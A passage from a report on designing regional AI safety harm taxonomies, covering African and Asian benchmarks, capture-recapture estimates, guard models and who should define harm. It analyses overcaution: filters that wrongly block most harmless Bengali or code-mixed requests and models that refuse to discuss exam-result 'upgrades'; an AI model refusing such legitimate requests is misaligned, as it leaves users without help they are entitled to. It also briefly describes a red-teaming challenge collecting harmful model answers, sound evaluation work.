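Writing the answers down was harder than getting them. Many interviewers spoke a language fluently but couldn't write it well, and standard keyboards lack some of the characters needed. So they took notes in English, except for Swahili, and professional linguists translated the notes back. Interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English. Translation could similarly ruin a collection of fraud requests, because one slang word may be the only sign of a crime. A recording would preserve the word but might identify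 the speaker, so it may be better to write down the key phrase as the person said it.

Verma and colleagues collected 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 other languages. The Swahili part included 168 terms for groups of people that were not in an earlier Swahili collection, and only four that were. Local recruitment evidently found terms that earlier methods had missed. But the calls probably missed people in remote areas without a phone or a reliable connection. Interviewers would have to visit them.

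The recruitment and language work should transfer to local threats more easily than the questionnaire, because almost anyone can repeat a stereotype but few people know how a particular fraud works. Those who do may not want to explain it to a stranger in 15 minutes, so longer interviews through a trusted organisation would probably work better.

Questions about crime can also produce prejudice instead of information. SAFARI contains 128 stereotypes about witchcraft, juju or ritual, most of them about ethnic groups. It also contains stereotypes that portray Igbo or Kikuyu people as obsessed with money. An interviewer who asks who commits fraud locally will probably hear similar stereotypes. Asking what happened and how the money moved is more useful.

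### Estimating what nobody found

Even a large collection doesn't show how many threats it has missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the lake probably contains many they have never caught.

The following example is invented. One team finds 40 types of local threat in court files. Another finds 30 through community interviews, and 20 of these are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found half of the first team's threats. If it also found half of all threats, the total is twice 30:

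estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 types, so about ten are still missing.

The second sample must be independent of the first, as the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains. Suppose instead that both teams relied partly on the same newspaper, and 25 types appeared on both lists. The teams would have found 45 types and estimated a total of 40 × 30 ÷ 25 = 48, so they would think only three were missing. If the true total were still 60, they would have missed 15. Sharing the newspaper would have led them to find fewer types and underestimate how many they had missed.

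Asking a language model for suggestions could have the same effect, because its training data probably includes the same newspapers. Even two teams with separate sources will tend to find the most conspicuous threats, such as romance fraud, which also inflates the overlap. With several lists, statisticians can try to model the dependence between them, which is the subject of *Nonparametric Density Estimation for Capture-Recapture* (2013). Statistical models can't do much about threats that none of the sources could have found.

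The teams also have to agree on what counts as one type. If one lists "job scams" and the other lists five kinds of job scam, the overlap between their lists means very little. The estimate is most useful as a warning that a collection is incomplete, and a low figure isn't a good reason to stop looking.

Criminologists have used capture-recapture to estimate numbers of offenders. *Estimating the Size of Criminal Populations* (Rossmo and Routledge, 1990) applied it to fugitives and street prostitutes in Vancouver. Van der Heijden and colleagues used repeat arrests in place of a second list to estimate how many people owned illegal guns in five Dutch regions. Police there caught 2,561 people with an illegal gun once in 1998–99, 72 twice and five three times. Because repeat arrests were so rare, the model's estimate of owners never caught was about 60,000, nearly 23 for each one caught.

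That model assumes that one arrest doesn't affect the chance of another. If people leave their guns at home after an arrest, or go to prison, repeat arrests become rarer and the estimate is too high. Van der Heijden and colleagues consider the method useful if researchers apply it with care.

The African challenge could have provided some data for such an estimate. When several people independently submit the same attack, the repetition is a clue to what share of the possible attacks they have found. The organisers removed these duplicates from the benchmark, which makes sense for a test set, but they could also publish how many people submitted each attack.

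### Protecting informants and annotators

People who describe a local crime may be in danger from the offenders, and sometimes from the police. A Nigerian gunsmith who talks about unlicensed work is admitting to a serious crime. Removing the gunsmith's name won't help much if only one workshop in the district makes that kind of gun. Interviewers can leave out the district, ask what people in the trade generally do, and delete contact details after paying the participant. In SAFARI, participants could skip any question or withdraw, and the researchers labelled their answers with codes that could not identify them.

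Police officers may be unable to share details of their cases. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation, and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* describes how academics can still work with officers to build a model of a crime. They first ask the officers which features best describe how the crime unfolds. A taxonomy team could use the same approach to learn the general form of a fraud without seeing any case files.

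The work can also distress the people who write and label the examples. Someone who has escaped from a fraud training house may be the best judge of whether a threat to a recruit is realistic, and also the most upset by reading a hundred such threats. Teams should let annotators refuse particular subjects without losing pay and limit how much of this material anyone reads in a day.

### Open, partial and restricted release

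Offenders could also use a detailed collection of local threats as a guide, but a taxonomy needs much less detail than a criminal does. A grader has to know that people alter examination result slips, but not how they make the result look genuine. Test prompts don't need working answers either. The African challenge required participants to submit the model's harmful answers as evidence, but these were more useful to the judges than they are to the public.

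| Release | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | SAFARI | Anyone can check, correct and reuse it | Offenders can read it, and developers can train on the test items |
| Partial | AILuminate's prompts | Outsiders can judge the style of the items while most stay secret | Outsiders can't check which threats are missing |
| Restricted | Police case files | Protects informants and live investigations | Few people can find mistakes |

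Verma and colleagues say that people should use SAFARI only to evaluate and improve models. But the data are on a public website, so this limit depends largely on goodwill. That risk is reasonable for stereotypes, which are already common knowledge where they circulate. Goodwill would be poor protection for a description of how a gang gets stolen money past a particular bank.

A team can publish definitions and harmless examples, which help outsiders find gaps and are of little use to offenders. It can share harmful prompts with testers who have agreed to conditions, and leave interview notes with the organisation that collected them. The testers should include researchers from the countries where the knowledge came from. Otherwise a company in California could use what a Ghanaian trader told an interviewer, and researchers at a university in Accra would have no way to check whether the company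 had understood it.

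## How can shared and regional categories be combined in one taxonomy?

After collecting local threats, a team has to decide where they go in the taxonomy. If it files them all under existing headings, it may end up with no test items for them. If it writes a separate list for each country, it will define fraud dozens of times and be unable to compare the results.

Many designers of multilingual safety tests have borrowed an existing list of harm categories without changing it. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) scored 27 safety benchmarks on where their harm categories came from. Twelve used a Western taxonomy unchanged, eight adapted one, and seven derived their categories locally. The scores are mostly one researcher's judgement, but a second scorer agreed with that researcher more on this question than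 on any other.

Regional adaptation can be shallow. The data for CultureGuard, a multilingual guard model, replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers but kept the underlying categories. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety went further and added seven national categories, including supernatural beliefs, regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state philosophy. More local categories aren't automatically better, though. Replacing identity numbers at least supplies local examples, while a category for separatism could easily lead to political opinions being classified as harmful.

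### 25 shared categories and 250 local ones

The simplest way to combine shared and local harms is to label each test item. According to Choi and colleagues, the 2024 Aya red-teaming data set has harmful prompts in eight languages, with each prompt labeled "global" or "local". A developer can use these labels to report one score for global harms and another for local harms. But "local" doesn't identify the place or explain why the harm is local, so a French prompt about housing fraud could depend on an institution in Marseille or in Dakar.

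Choi and colleagues built the distinction into the categories of XL-SafetyBench instead. Besides the 25 subcategories that all ten countries share, it has 25 for each country, or 250 local ones in all. The researchers chose these local ones in four steps:

1. For each country and heading, an AI model with web search proposed ten candidates, based on local laws, social problems and documented incidents.
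2. A second model checked them against five criteria. The two models repeated this up to three times, until seven candidates had passed.
3. Two native speakers rated the candidates independently. Either could reject one as irrelevant or as belonging under another heading.
4. The five candidates with the best average rank became entries.

The native speakers could choose among the model's suggestions, but the published procedure has no step for adding their own. They would never be shown a fraud that nobody has described online. They also ranked candidates by how closely each was tied to the country, giving the top rating to harms with no equivalent elsewhere. A damaging fraud that also exists in a neighboring country could therefore rank below a rare one that is unique. Even on how closely a harm was tied to the country, the raters agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is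 chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The same label can cover different harms. "Migrant worker abuse" appears under both South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Korean entry concerns a state permit system for workers in farming and small factories, while the Emirati one concerns *kafala*, which ties a worker's legal status to a sponsor. Choi and colleagues accept this as a limit of English labels.

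Related harms also end up under different headings, which is a bigger problem. The "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory comes under hate in France but under political misinformation in Germany and the United States. Türkiye's "exam cheating rings" come under crime, while South Korea's "university admissions fraud" comes under socioeconomic conflict. Anyone comparing education fraud across countries would have to search every heading.

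Several entries are topics rather than harmful acts, such as "Yellow Vest protests" in France and "Rust Belt decline" in the United States. This causes few problems in the benchmark, because the researchers wrote explicitly harmful requests under each label. But a developer who copied the labels into a filter could end up blocking questions about a protest movement or a closed steelworks.

### African sources for some categories, but not for crime

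*AfriGuard* uses the same ten categories for all its countries and puts the local content into scenarios. It also publishes the sources for each category. African policy work, mainly the paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, informed six of them: political manipulation, privacy, sexual exploitation, high-risk advice, systemic risks and ethical risks. The crime and violence categories, which would probably cover Yahoo-Yahoo and Dane guns, have no African source. They come only from JailbreakBench and Anthropic's usage policy.

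That may not matter much for the definitions, since fraud needs local examples more than it needs a new definition. Overlap between categories is a bigger problem. The crime category includes fraud and scams, but the ethical category includes deception and social engineering that "may not necessarily be illegal". An annotator could reasonably put an offer to "upgrade" an examination result in either category.

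The researchers had to add local threats through the scenarios. Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios for each language, using a country, a category and a subcategory that the researchers supplied. They chose this model partly because others sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three native speakers then rated each scenario from 1 to 5 for plausibility and cultural authenticity, and the researchers counted 3 or above as good. By this lenient standard, more than 98% of scenarios passed in nine languages and about 85% in Wolof.

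Some of the disputed scenarios were too rare for the annotators to have heard of, so the researchers looked for news reports and Facebook posts to confirm them. That was sensible, because speaking a language doesn't make somebody an authority on local crime. Most of the annotators had backgrounds in linguistics or translation. One Swahili scenario concerns fake charity appeals for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but *AfriGuard* lists its Swahili team under Kenya.

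### Starting from experts' questions

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) uses rules for particular situations instead of fixed categories. It began with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, bankers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a project led by Google. GPT-5 received each question with its country, subject and type of harm, and wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them.

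One of the questions concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. A general health misinformation category would cover this belief, but a written rule can also specify how the assistant should correct it. However, the experts contributed to these rules only indirectly, because GPT-5 set the requirements for a good answer. For the English rules, the researchers describe only automated checks of structure.

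*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) organises training data for Southeast Asia by 53 cultural topics, such as food, festivals and politics. Language models generated the data, and 32 native speakers checked 100 samples each, finding 8% to be poor in both writing and labelling. Organising by topic can bring in subjects that a list of crimes would miss, but somebody still has to decide what would make a sentence about a festival harmful. *SEA-Guard* also uses a "sensitive" label between "safe" and "harmful", which could suit requests that are acceptable in one country and not in another.

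### Severity that depends on the place

A loss that one country can absorb may ruin another. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for the most severe AI risks in Africa that takes account of this. It describes a risk as a combination of a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger cause harm) and exposure (the people and systems the danger can reach). Its example is a worldwide malaria eradication campaign in the 1950s and 1960s, which succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but public health systems were weaker.

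Ireri and colleagues call a harm critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people over months or hundreds within weeks, or if it costs a country 5% of its annual GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI instead use a fixed economic threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues point out that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's GDP but 150% of Kenya's. Measuring losses against GDP is fairer, but they don't adjust the death threshold for population, so the same number applies to Nigeria and to São Tomé and Príncipe, which has fewer than 250,000 people.

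Hardly any of the frauds and weapons in the earlier sections would meet the framework's criteria. For Kenya, the threshold of 5% of GDP is about $6.5 billion, roughly 1,700 times the $3.8 million that thieves are estimated to have taken through fraudulent SIM cards. The framework also requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system, but forgers altered result slips long before chatbots existed. These criteria are reasonable for extreme risks, but a taxonomy of everyday crime needs less strict ones. It could still measure harm against the local economy and separate hazard from vulnerability, as the framework does.

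### What these projects left out

None of these projects describes using police records, victim surveys, interviews with offenders or crime scripts to choose its categories. The web searches behind XL-SafetyBench probably found news about crime and perhaps some research, but its local raters needed expertise in fields such as AI safety, law or linguistics, not policing. *UbuntuGuard*'s themes are misinformation, public interest, stereotypes, hate speech and expert advice. Ireri and colleagues come closest, because they set their thresholds against real massacres and political crises and recommend working backwards from known harms, though they had no reason to study ordinary fraud.

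For the most part, these regional categories have only been shown to sound authentic. A native speaker can confirm that a scenario sounds Nigerian, but not how often it happens, which step needs a written message, or whether fraudsters still use the method.

### The UN's classification of crime

Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because each country defines crimes in its own laws. One country's figure for burglary may include acts that another counts as theft. In 2015 the United Nations endorsed the International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes (ICCS), which sorts crimes by what people do rather than by their legal names. It has 11 top-level categories, with up to three levels beneath them. Fraud and forgery are separate entries under "acts involving fraud, deception or corruption", while weapons offences come under public safety and state security.

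To use the ICCS, a national statistics office reads each offence in its own law, works out what conduct the offence covers and records the matching category in a correspondence table. Assigning several national offences to one category is easy, but it is harder when one offence, or one heading in the police figures, covers conduct from several categories, because the office needs details of individual cases to divide the count.

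For example, an office that recorded every offence under Nigeria's *Examination Malpractices Act* as "examination malpractice" would have to split that figure among the shared categories. Altering a result slip would count as forgery, stealing a question paper as theft, and sitting an examination in someone else's name probably as fraud. If Ghana prosecuted the same acts under different laws, its table would map them to the same three categories.

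The ICCS also has tags for details that apply across categories, such as whether the offender completed the crime, used a weapon or used a computer. A romance scam is therefore fraud whether the fraudster sends letters or Facebook messages, and the computer tag distinguishes the two.

AI taxonomies could borrow most of the ICCS's approach. They could define shared categories by conduct, publish a table that links local names to those categories, and record the place and institution as tags. Jeonse fraud would be classified as fraud, with tags for South Korea and rental deposits, and would not need a separate Korean definition. An AI taxonomy could also copy the ICCS's category for acts that fit nowhere else. If many cases accumulated there, that would suggest a missing category.

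The analogy also fails in two other ways. A statistician classifies an act after somebody has reported it, usually with a description of what happened, while a model often has only one sentence from a stranger who may be a fraudster, a victim or a novelist. The ICCS also puts each act in one category to avoid double counting, but an AI taxonomy should allow several labels because a single scam call can involve privacy, impersonation and fraud at once.

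Crime and AI harm also overlap only partly. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may break no law, and there are good reasons for a model to discuss some conduct that certain governments punish. A correspondence table can show that an act is an offence in a particular country, but someone still has to decide whether a model should treat it as harmful.

### A full entry: forged examination results

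An entry for the forged result slip could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conduct | Altering or inventing an official examination result, or taking money for a promise to do so |
| Shared parent | Fraud and forgery (in AILuminate, nonviolent crimes) |
| Institution | West African Examinations Council |
| Places | Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone, Liberia and The Gambia |
| Local names | WASSCE, result slip, "upgrade". "Expo" in Nigeria and "apor" in Ghana usually mean leaked questions, which need a separate entry |
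| Script steps | Find a candidate with poor results; make an offer; take payment; supply a false result or disappear; present the result to a university or employer; get past its checks |
| Do not help with | Advertisements for the service, false documents, or replies that would deceive an admissions officer |
| Benign counterparts | How to check a result, correct a misspelt name or ask for a review; how a university can verify a slip; why the Council warns about "upgrades" |
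| Ambiguous request | "Can someone upgrade my result before admissions close?" Warn the candidate about the scam and explain the official options |
| Severity | Low for physical harm, moderate for money and for trust in certificates. Higher if the user works for a school or the Council, or wants many results |
| Evidence | Nigerian law of 1999; the Council's warning to Ghanaians in 2025. No figures yet on frequency or on the use of AI |
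| Related entries | Exam cheating rings (Türkiye); university admissions fraud (South Korea) |
| Dates | Written December 2026. Review slang and payment methods by June 2027, and the law by December 2027 |

The entry belongs to an institution because the Council serves five countries. A taxonomy with a quota for each country would have to repeat the entry five times, or might leave it out because it isn't unique to any of them. National differences, such as penalties, can go in notes.

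The conduct row covers two crimes with different victims. If the seller supplies a forged slip, the victims are the university and the honest applicants. If the seller takes the fee and disappears, the victim is the candidate. The ICCS would classify the first as forgery and the second as fraud, but a chatbot may receive the same opening question in both cases. A model that refuses to discuss "upgrades" at all leaves the candidate with only the seller's account of how they work.

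The evidence row should state that there is little evidence. Withholding a result over suspected cheating is different from finding an altered slip, so the row shouldn't cite the 167,486 results that, according to ICIR, the Council withheld over malpractice. The severity rating is therefore a judgement. It could draw on Ireri and colleagues' distinction, since forged slips are a hazard everywhere but do more damage where universities don't verify them. The higher rating for insiders follows Nigerian law, which gives them a longer sentence.

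For each step of the script where a model could help, a team might write a few harmful test requests and pair each with a harmless one. Matching requests about an American SAT score report would show whether a failure is regional or a general problem with forgery.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.94%.

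| Traffic (one million requests) | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, as in many test sets | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

The first two rows show the same filter and differ only in the traffic. *AfriGuard* has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts by design, which is useful for comparing models but makes a filter's flags look more reliable than they would be in real use. Mustafa and Wu recommend testing under more realistic conditions for this reason. They also found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measured false alarms systematically.

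Catching more harmful requests hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. A filter that caught all 100 would still be right in only 1% of its flags. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that share much more, as the last row shows. For a regional entry, cutting false alarms depends largely on good benign counterparts.

Adding filters can increase the number of harmless requests that get flagged. If a developer built a separate filter for each of the 250 local entries in XL-SafetyBench, and each independently flagged 1% of harmless requests, together they would flag 92% of those requests (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). Real filters would flag some of the same requests, so the total would be lower, but using the local entries as examples for one shared filter is still safer.

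Unfamiliar language alone can cause false alarms. Mustafa and Wu describe filters that block text a model scores as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks tend to look odd. In one test, these filters blocked 87% of harmless requests in Bengali and 98% of harmless requests that mixed languages. They might also block harmless requests from a Nigerian who switches between English and Yoruba.

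The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the flag. If flagged requests are refused, nearly 10,000 people in the example get no answer. If they go to a second check of the same quality, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so nearly half of the final flags are correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two models that have never encountered "upgrade" in this sense will probably make the same mistake.

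### Keeping scores comparable

Regional entries can make an overall score meaningless. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the shared test items and 20% of the regional ones. If the test has 1,000 of each, the overall rate of harmful answers is 12.5%. If it has 1,000 shared items and 100 regional ones, the rate is 6.4%. The shared and regional scores should stay separate because the overall rate depends on the mix of items, even when the model is the same.

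The shared items can stay fixed until a new version of the test comes out, while regional teams update their own parts. Developers could compare models on the shared items worldwide and on the regional items within one region. Comparing a model's Korean regional score with its French one would mean little, because the two scores would cover different crimes, such as jeonse fraud in Korea and go-fast drug smuggling in France. Choi and colleagues also used a different language for each country, so they cannot separate the effects of language and place. They suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Nigeria and Ghana would also be a good pair, since English is an official language in both and they share an examining body.

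### Keeping entries current

A long taxonomy takes a lot of work to maintain. If two people each spent half an hour on every one of the 250 local entries in XL-SafetyBench, twice a year, they would need 500 hours a year. Extending the same design to all 54 African countries would add 1,350 entries. Quotas would add to the work, because a team that must supply five entries under every heading will keep weak ones.

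When an offence seems to have disappeared, the team can mark its entry as dormant and keep a few test items in case it returns. If an entry has no evidence and no test items after two reviews, the team should probably remove it.

### Guard models that read a local policy

Most guard models learn a fixed list of categories during training, so adding a new boundary usually requires retraining. Some newer ones, such as DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, instead receive a written policy with each conversation and check whether the conversation breaks it, so a developer can change a rule by editing the text. The operator of a Ghanaian admissions service could add the entry on forged results today, and a shop in Singapore could have a rule about e-cigarettes that doesn't apply in London.

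When Abdullahi and colleagues tested guard models on their African rules, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy, scored far higher than most of the guards with fixed categories. With everything in English, its smaller version had an F1 of 97%, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Llama Guard was applying its own categories of harm, and a conversation can break a rule about how to discuss smoking without being unsafe under those categories. Large general models did about as well as the policy-reading guards, so a developer may not need a specialised guard.

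Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better on African-language conversations when the policy stayed in English. Translating the policy cut the larger version's score from 81% to 52%. DynaGuard did better with translated policies, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Poor translation may be part of the explanation, although a quality filter had removed the worst examples. Only 98 of 388 Igbo test pairs passed the filter, mainly because the policies translated badly. A team could keep one authoritative English policy and quote local terms in the original language.

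A fixed guard still has advantages. *AfriGuard* reports that small guards with 270 million parameters did about as well as much larger models, and these would take little compute to run on every request. The categories may not be needed in training. Fine-tuning a small multilingual chatbot on only requests and suitable answers raised its F1 for recognising harmful requests in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%, compared with 86.4% when it was also taught to name the category first. Another model responded differently, so developers should try both methods. People still need the categories to decide which examples to write.

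The two kinds of guard could work together, with a small fixed model for shared harms and a second model that is given the regional rules as text. The user's location is a poor guide to which rules apply, and sending every entry with every request would be slow and might make the second model less accurate. A developer would probably search the taxonomy for the entries most relevant to each request instead. That search depends on the local names in each entry, so if fraudsters start calling an "upgrade" something else, the guard may never receive the relevant rule.

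## Who should decide what counts as harm?

A developer whose guard model uses a written policy can ban a subject in one country by adding a sentence to that policy. This makes it easier to correct a misplaced boundary, but also to impose a ban that nobody outside the company has agreed to. At present, the developer usually makes the final decision. People who want more local control tend to argue that locals know more about local threats and have to live with the results. These two arguments should be considered separately because they support different conclusions.

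### The argument from knowledge

1. People near a threat recognise it sooner than a distant developer does.
2. A taxonomy is better when its writers can recognise the threats it should cover.
3. Whoever knows most about a threat should decide how the taxonomy treats it.
4. So people near the threat should decide.

Premise 1 is often true. A clerk at the West African Examinations Council would understand an offer to "upgrade" a result at once. But it isn't always clear who is near the harm. When a fraudster in Lagos deceives somebody in Leeds, the victim's bank may spot the method before anyone in Lagos who isn't involved. Local people may also know a great deal about a fraud but not how much a language model would help someone commit it, which the developer can test more easily.

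Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but premise 3 is doubtful. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he added that reasonable citizens might doubt the benefits of rule by college graduates or economists. Estlund thinks this possibility is enough to show that education doesn't justify authority over everyone.

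In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point, since a majority that has never heard of a fraud will judge it badly. But the reply works only if people can tell who knows best. *Political Authority and Expertise* objects that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. For example, an examinations clerk can say with confidence what a forged result slip looks like, but there is no comparable expert on whether a model should refuse to help a frightened villager repair a gun.

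The argument supports consultation, and a developer who ignores a local warning should have to explain why. When a test set is missing examples, consultation may be enough, because few people would object to adding a Ghanaian job scam. It may not be enough when a boundary is misplaced, because moving the boundary changes what people are allowed to ask.

### The argument from legitimacy

1. A model that follows a taxonomy will refuse some people harmless help, and will help some offenders hurt others.
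2. People who bear these costs should have a say in the rules.
3. Those people live in the region.
4. So people in the region should have a say.

Premise 1 is true, though a refusal is much milder than a law. Estlund was writing about governments that can coerce people, whereas a user refused by one chatbot can try another. Switching helps less if both developers took their harm categories from the same list.

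Premise 2 has to be limited to legitimate interests. Fraudsters also lose something when a model refuses them, but nobody thinks this entitles them to a vote on the definition of fraud. Somebody must therefore already have judged which interests are legitimate. Parliaments have the same problem, and they manage it imperfectly by letting people argue about the rules and try to change them later.

Premise 3 is often false. A Polish pensioner targeted by a scam compound in Cambodia has a stake in how models treat that scam, and so does a Nigerian student in Manchester whose messages a filter flags as suspicious. The argument supports giving a say to the people affected, wherever they live, not to a region as such, and even less to its government. Having a say also doesn't mean having a veto, because someone still has to choose if hunters, robbery victims and village defenders disagree about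 Dane guns.

### Who could have the final word?

| Candidate | Best claim to authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They can change a model quickly and see how people use it | They answer mainly to owners and customers |
| National governments | They make the law, and voters can remove some of them | They may protect themselves instead of the public |
| Regional bodies | They can pool experts and bargain with large companies | Their members are usually governments |
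| Subject experts | They know how an offence works | Knowing about fraud is not a mandate to restrict speech |
| Affected communities | They bear the harm or the restriction | They disagree, and someone has to choose who speaks for them |

Developers have a better case for deciding what counts as harm than their critics usually admit. A new scam may spread in weeks, and only the developer can change the model that quickly. A company can also apply one standard consistently, while a committee of fifty governments might never agree on one.

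Many governments have shown little interest in defining AI harms. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examine speeches, press releases and national strategies, and argue that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to its safety. If such a government were given authority over a taxonomy, a contractor might end up writing it.

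Communities can do more to decide what counts as harm than developers may expect, provided the categories are simple. *Queering the Audits* (2026), an account of how queer communities can audit AI systems, adapts a framework first written for risks to children online. Its categories describe the relationship between a system and its user, such as what the system produces or what conduct it enables, so participants can use their own experience without understanding the model.

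### The case for an African safety institute

Liz Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that international safety work measures the wrong half of the problem. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or assist a biological attack, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use a system. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal.

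Safety rules take strong institutions for granted. A transparency report is useful where courts, regulators and journalists can act on it, but may change nothing where those institutions are weak. A model can therefore pass every test in the country where it was built and still cause harm elsewhere.

Orembo wants a regional institute that would work through the African Union. Fifty-four countries could not each afford a sophisticated testing body, so they would pool their experts. Civil society groups would take part because they often learn of harms before those harms reach any formal reporting system.

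This is mainly an argument from knowledge. It makes a good case for producing safety evidence in Africa, but it doesn't show that the African Union should make the final decision about what counts as harm. Many of Orembo's examples also fall outside a taxonomy of harmful requests. For example, nobody asks a credit-scoring system to do anything wrong, so finding the harm would require auditing its decisions.

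Some philosophers would resist such a broad idea of safety. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the word "safety" has expanded to cover less severe problems and new kinds of problem. An institute responsible for everything from bioweapons to welfare appeals might struggle to decide what to test first. But some of Orembo's cases would count as safety problems under almost any definition. For example, she cites a UN scientific panel that found AI mistranslating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

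Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, had already proposed a similar institute as part of a five-point plan:

- a policy based on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's effects;
- an African AI Safety Institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

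Only 11 of 41 African countries showed evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, in data that ended in November 2023. A proposed institute would test locally developed models, study regional risks and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Obtaining that computing power would be hard because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

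The forum could be important because one of its jobs would be to negotiate collectively with technology companies. Spiniello (2026) observes in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that many countries can now take part in debates on AI rules, while control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated. A company in California could ignore an African institute's entry on threats of spiritual harm, even an excellent one, but would find that harder if the continent's governments were negotiating together.

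Two new African organisations could supply evidence about harm, but companies have no obligation to adopt their definitions of it. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) announced a laboratory at the University of Cape Town with Canadian and British public funding. In October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched a centre to assess AI systems, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre's testing laboratory is still only a proposal. It plans to apply international standards while taking account of African languages, data and social conditions, so it would mainly adapt existing rules rather than write its own.

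### Vernacularization

*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) borrows an idea from the anthropology of human rights. Sally Engle Merry used "vernacularization" for the way communities take up general principles and rework them in their own terms. Communities that vernacularize a list of harms decide what it means in their setting, rather than receiving a translation of a finished list.

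The paper's example is education, a sector rather than a region. Kennedy and Vargas Campos describe four ways schools differ from the rest of society. Pupils need room to make mistakes in front of others, teachers have unusual authority, learning depends on relationships, and the aim is to change people. They then rework one general category.

| | General version | Education version |
|---|---|---|
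| Name | Misinformation harms | Accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms |
| What goes wrong | People form false beliefs | Learners receive material that looks right but is wrong, or rests on rejected reasoning |
| Direct effects | Less trust in real information and in institutions | Poor results, "learning debt", and strain between pupils and teachers |
| Wider effects | Not specific to schools | Graduates without the skills they need, and less trust in teaching |

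The exercise identifies a victim the general definition would miss. If an AI tutor teaches something false, the pupil does badly and people may blame the teacher. Kennedy and Vargas Campos call this a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame when a system fails. A developer who thought only about false beliefs would have no reason to ask how an error affects teachers.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos say that communities must drive the process, but their education example doesn't follow this method very closely. They built it from published theory and describe no sessions with teachers or pupils. They call it one plausible result. They also acknowledge that the method takes time and money, and that groups with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part.

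They argue that the conflict between global rules and local values disappears once people stop treating the rules as doctrine. That may work for a school's discussion of its values, but a guard model has to label a request safe or unsafe, so whichever version of the rules the developer installs becomes doctrine. Vernacularization is a good way to write a local entry, and Kennedy and Vargas Campos sensibly want such entries to supplement general lists. But vernacularization provides no rule for resolving disagreements between a community and a developer.

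### Crime is not the same as harm

National law is an imperfect guide to what counts as harm. It shows what legislatures have decided to forbid, but criminologists have long pointed out that crime and harm are different. Some, including Paddy Hillyard and Steve Tombs, note that the law punishes some acts that hurt hardly anyone and permits others that hurt many people. They have argued for studying social harm directly, an approach called zemiology.

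| | Serious harm to others | Little or no harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Crime in Nigeria | Selling forged examination results | Joining a gay organisation |
| Usually lawful | Credit scoring that shuts out informal workers | Asking how to store an inherited Dane gun |

Nigeria's Same Sex Marriage (Prohibition) Act of 2013 sets a ten-year prison sentence for taking part in a gay organisation. The sentence for altering an examination result is four years, so the length of a sentence is a poor guide to harm.

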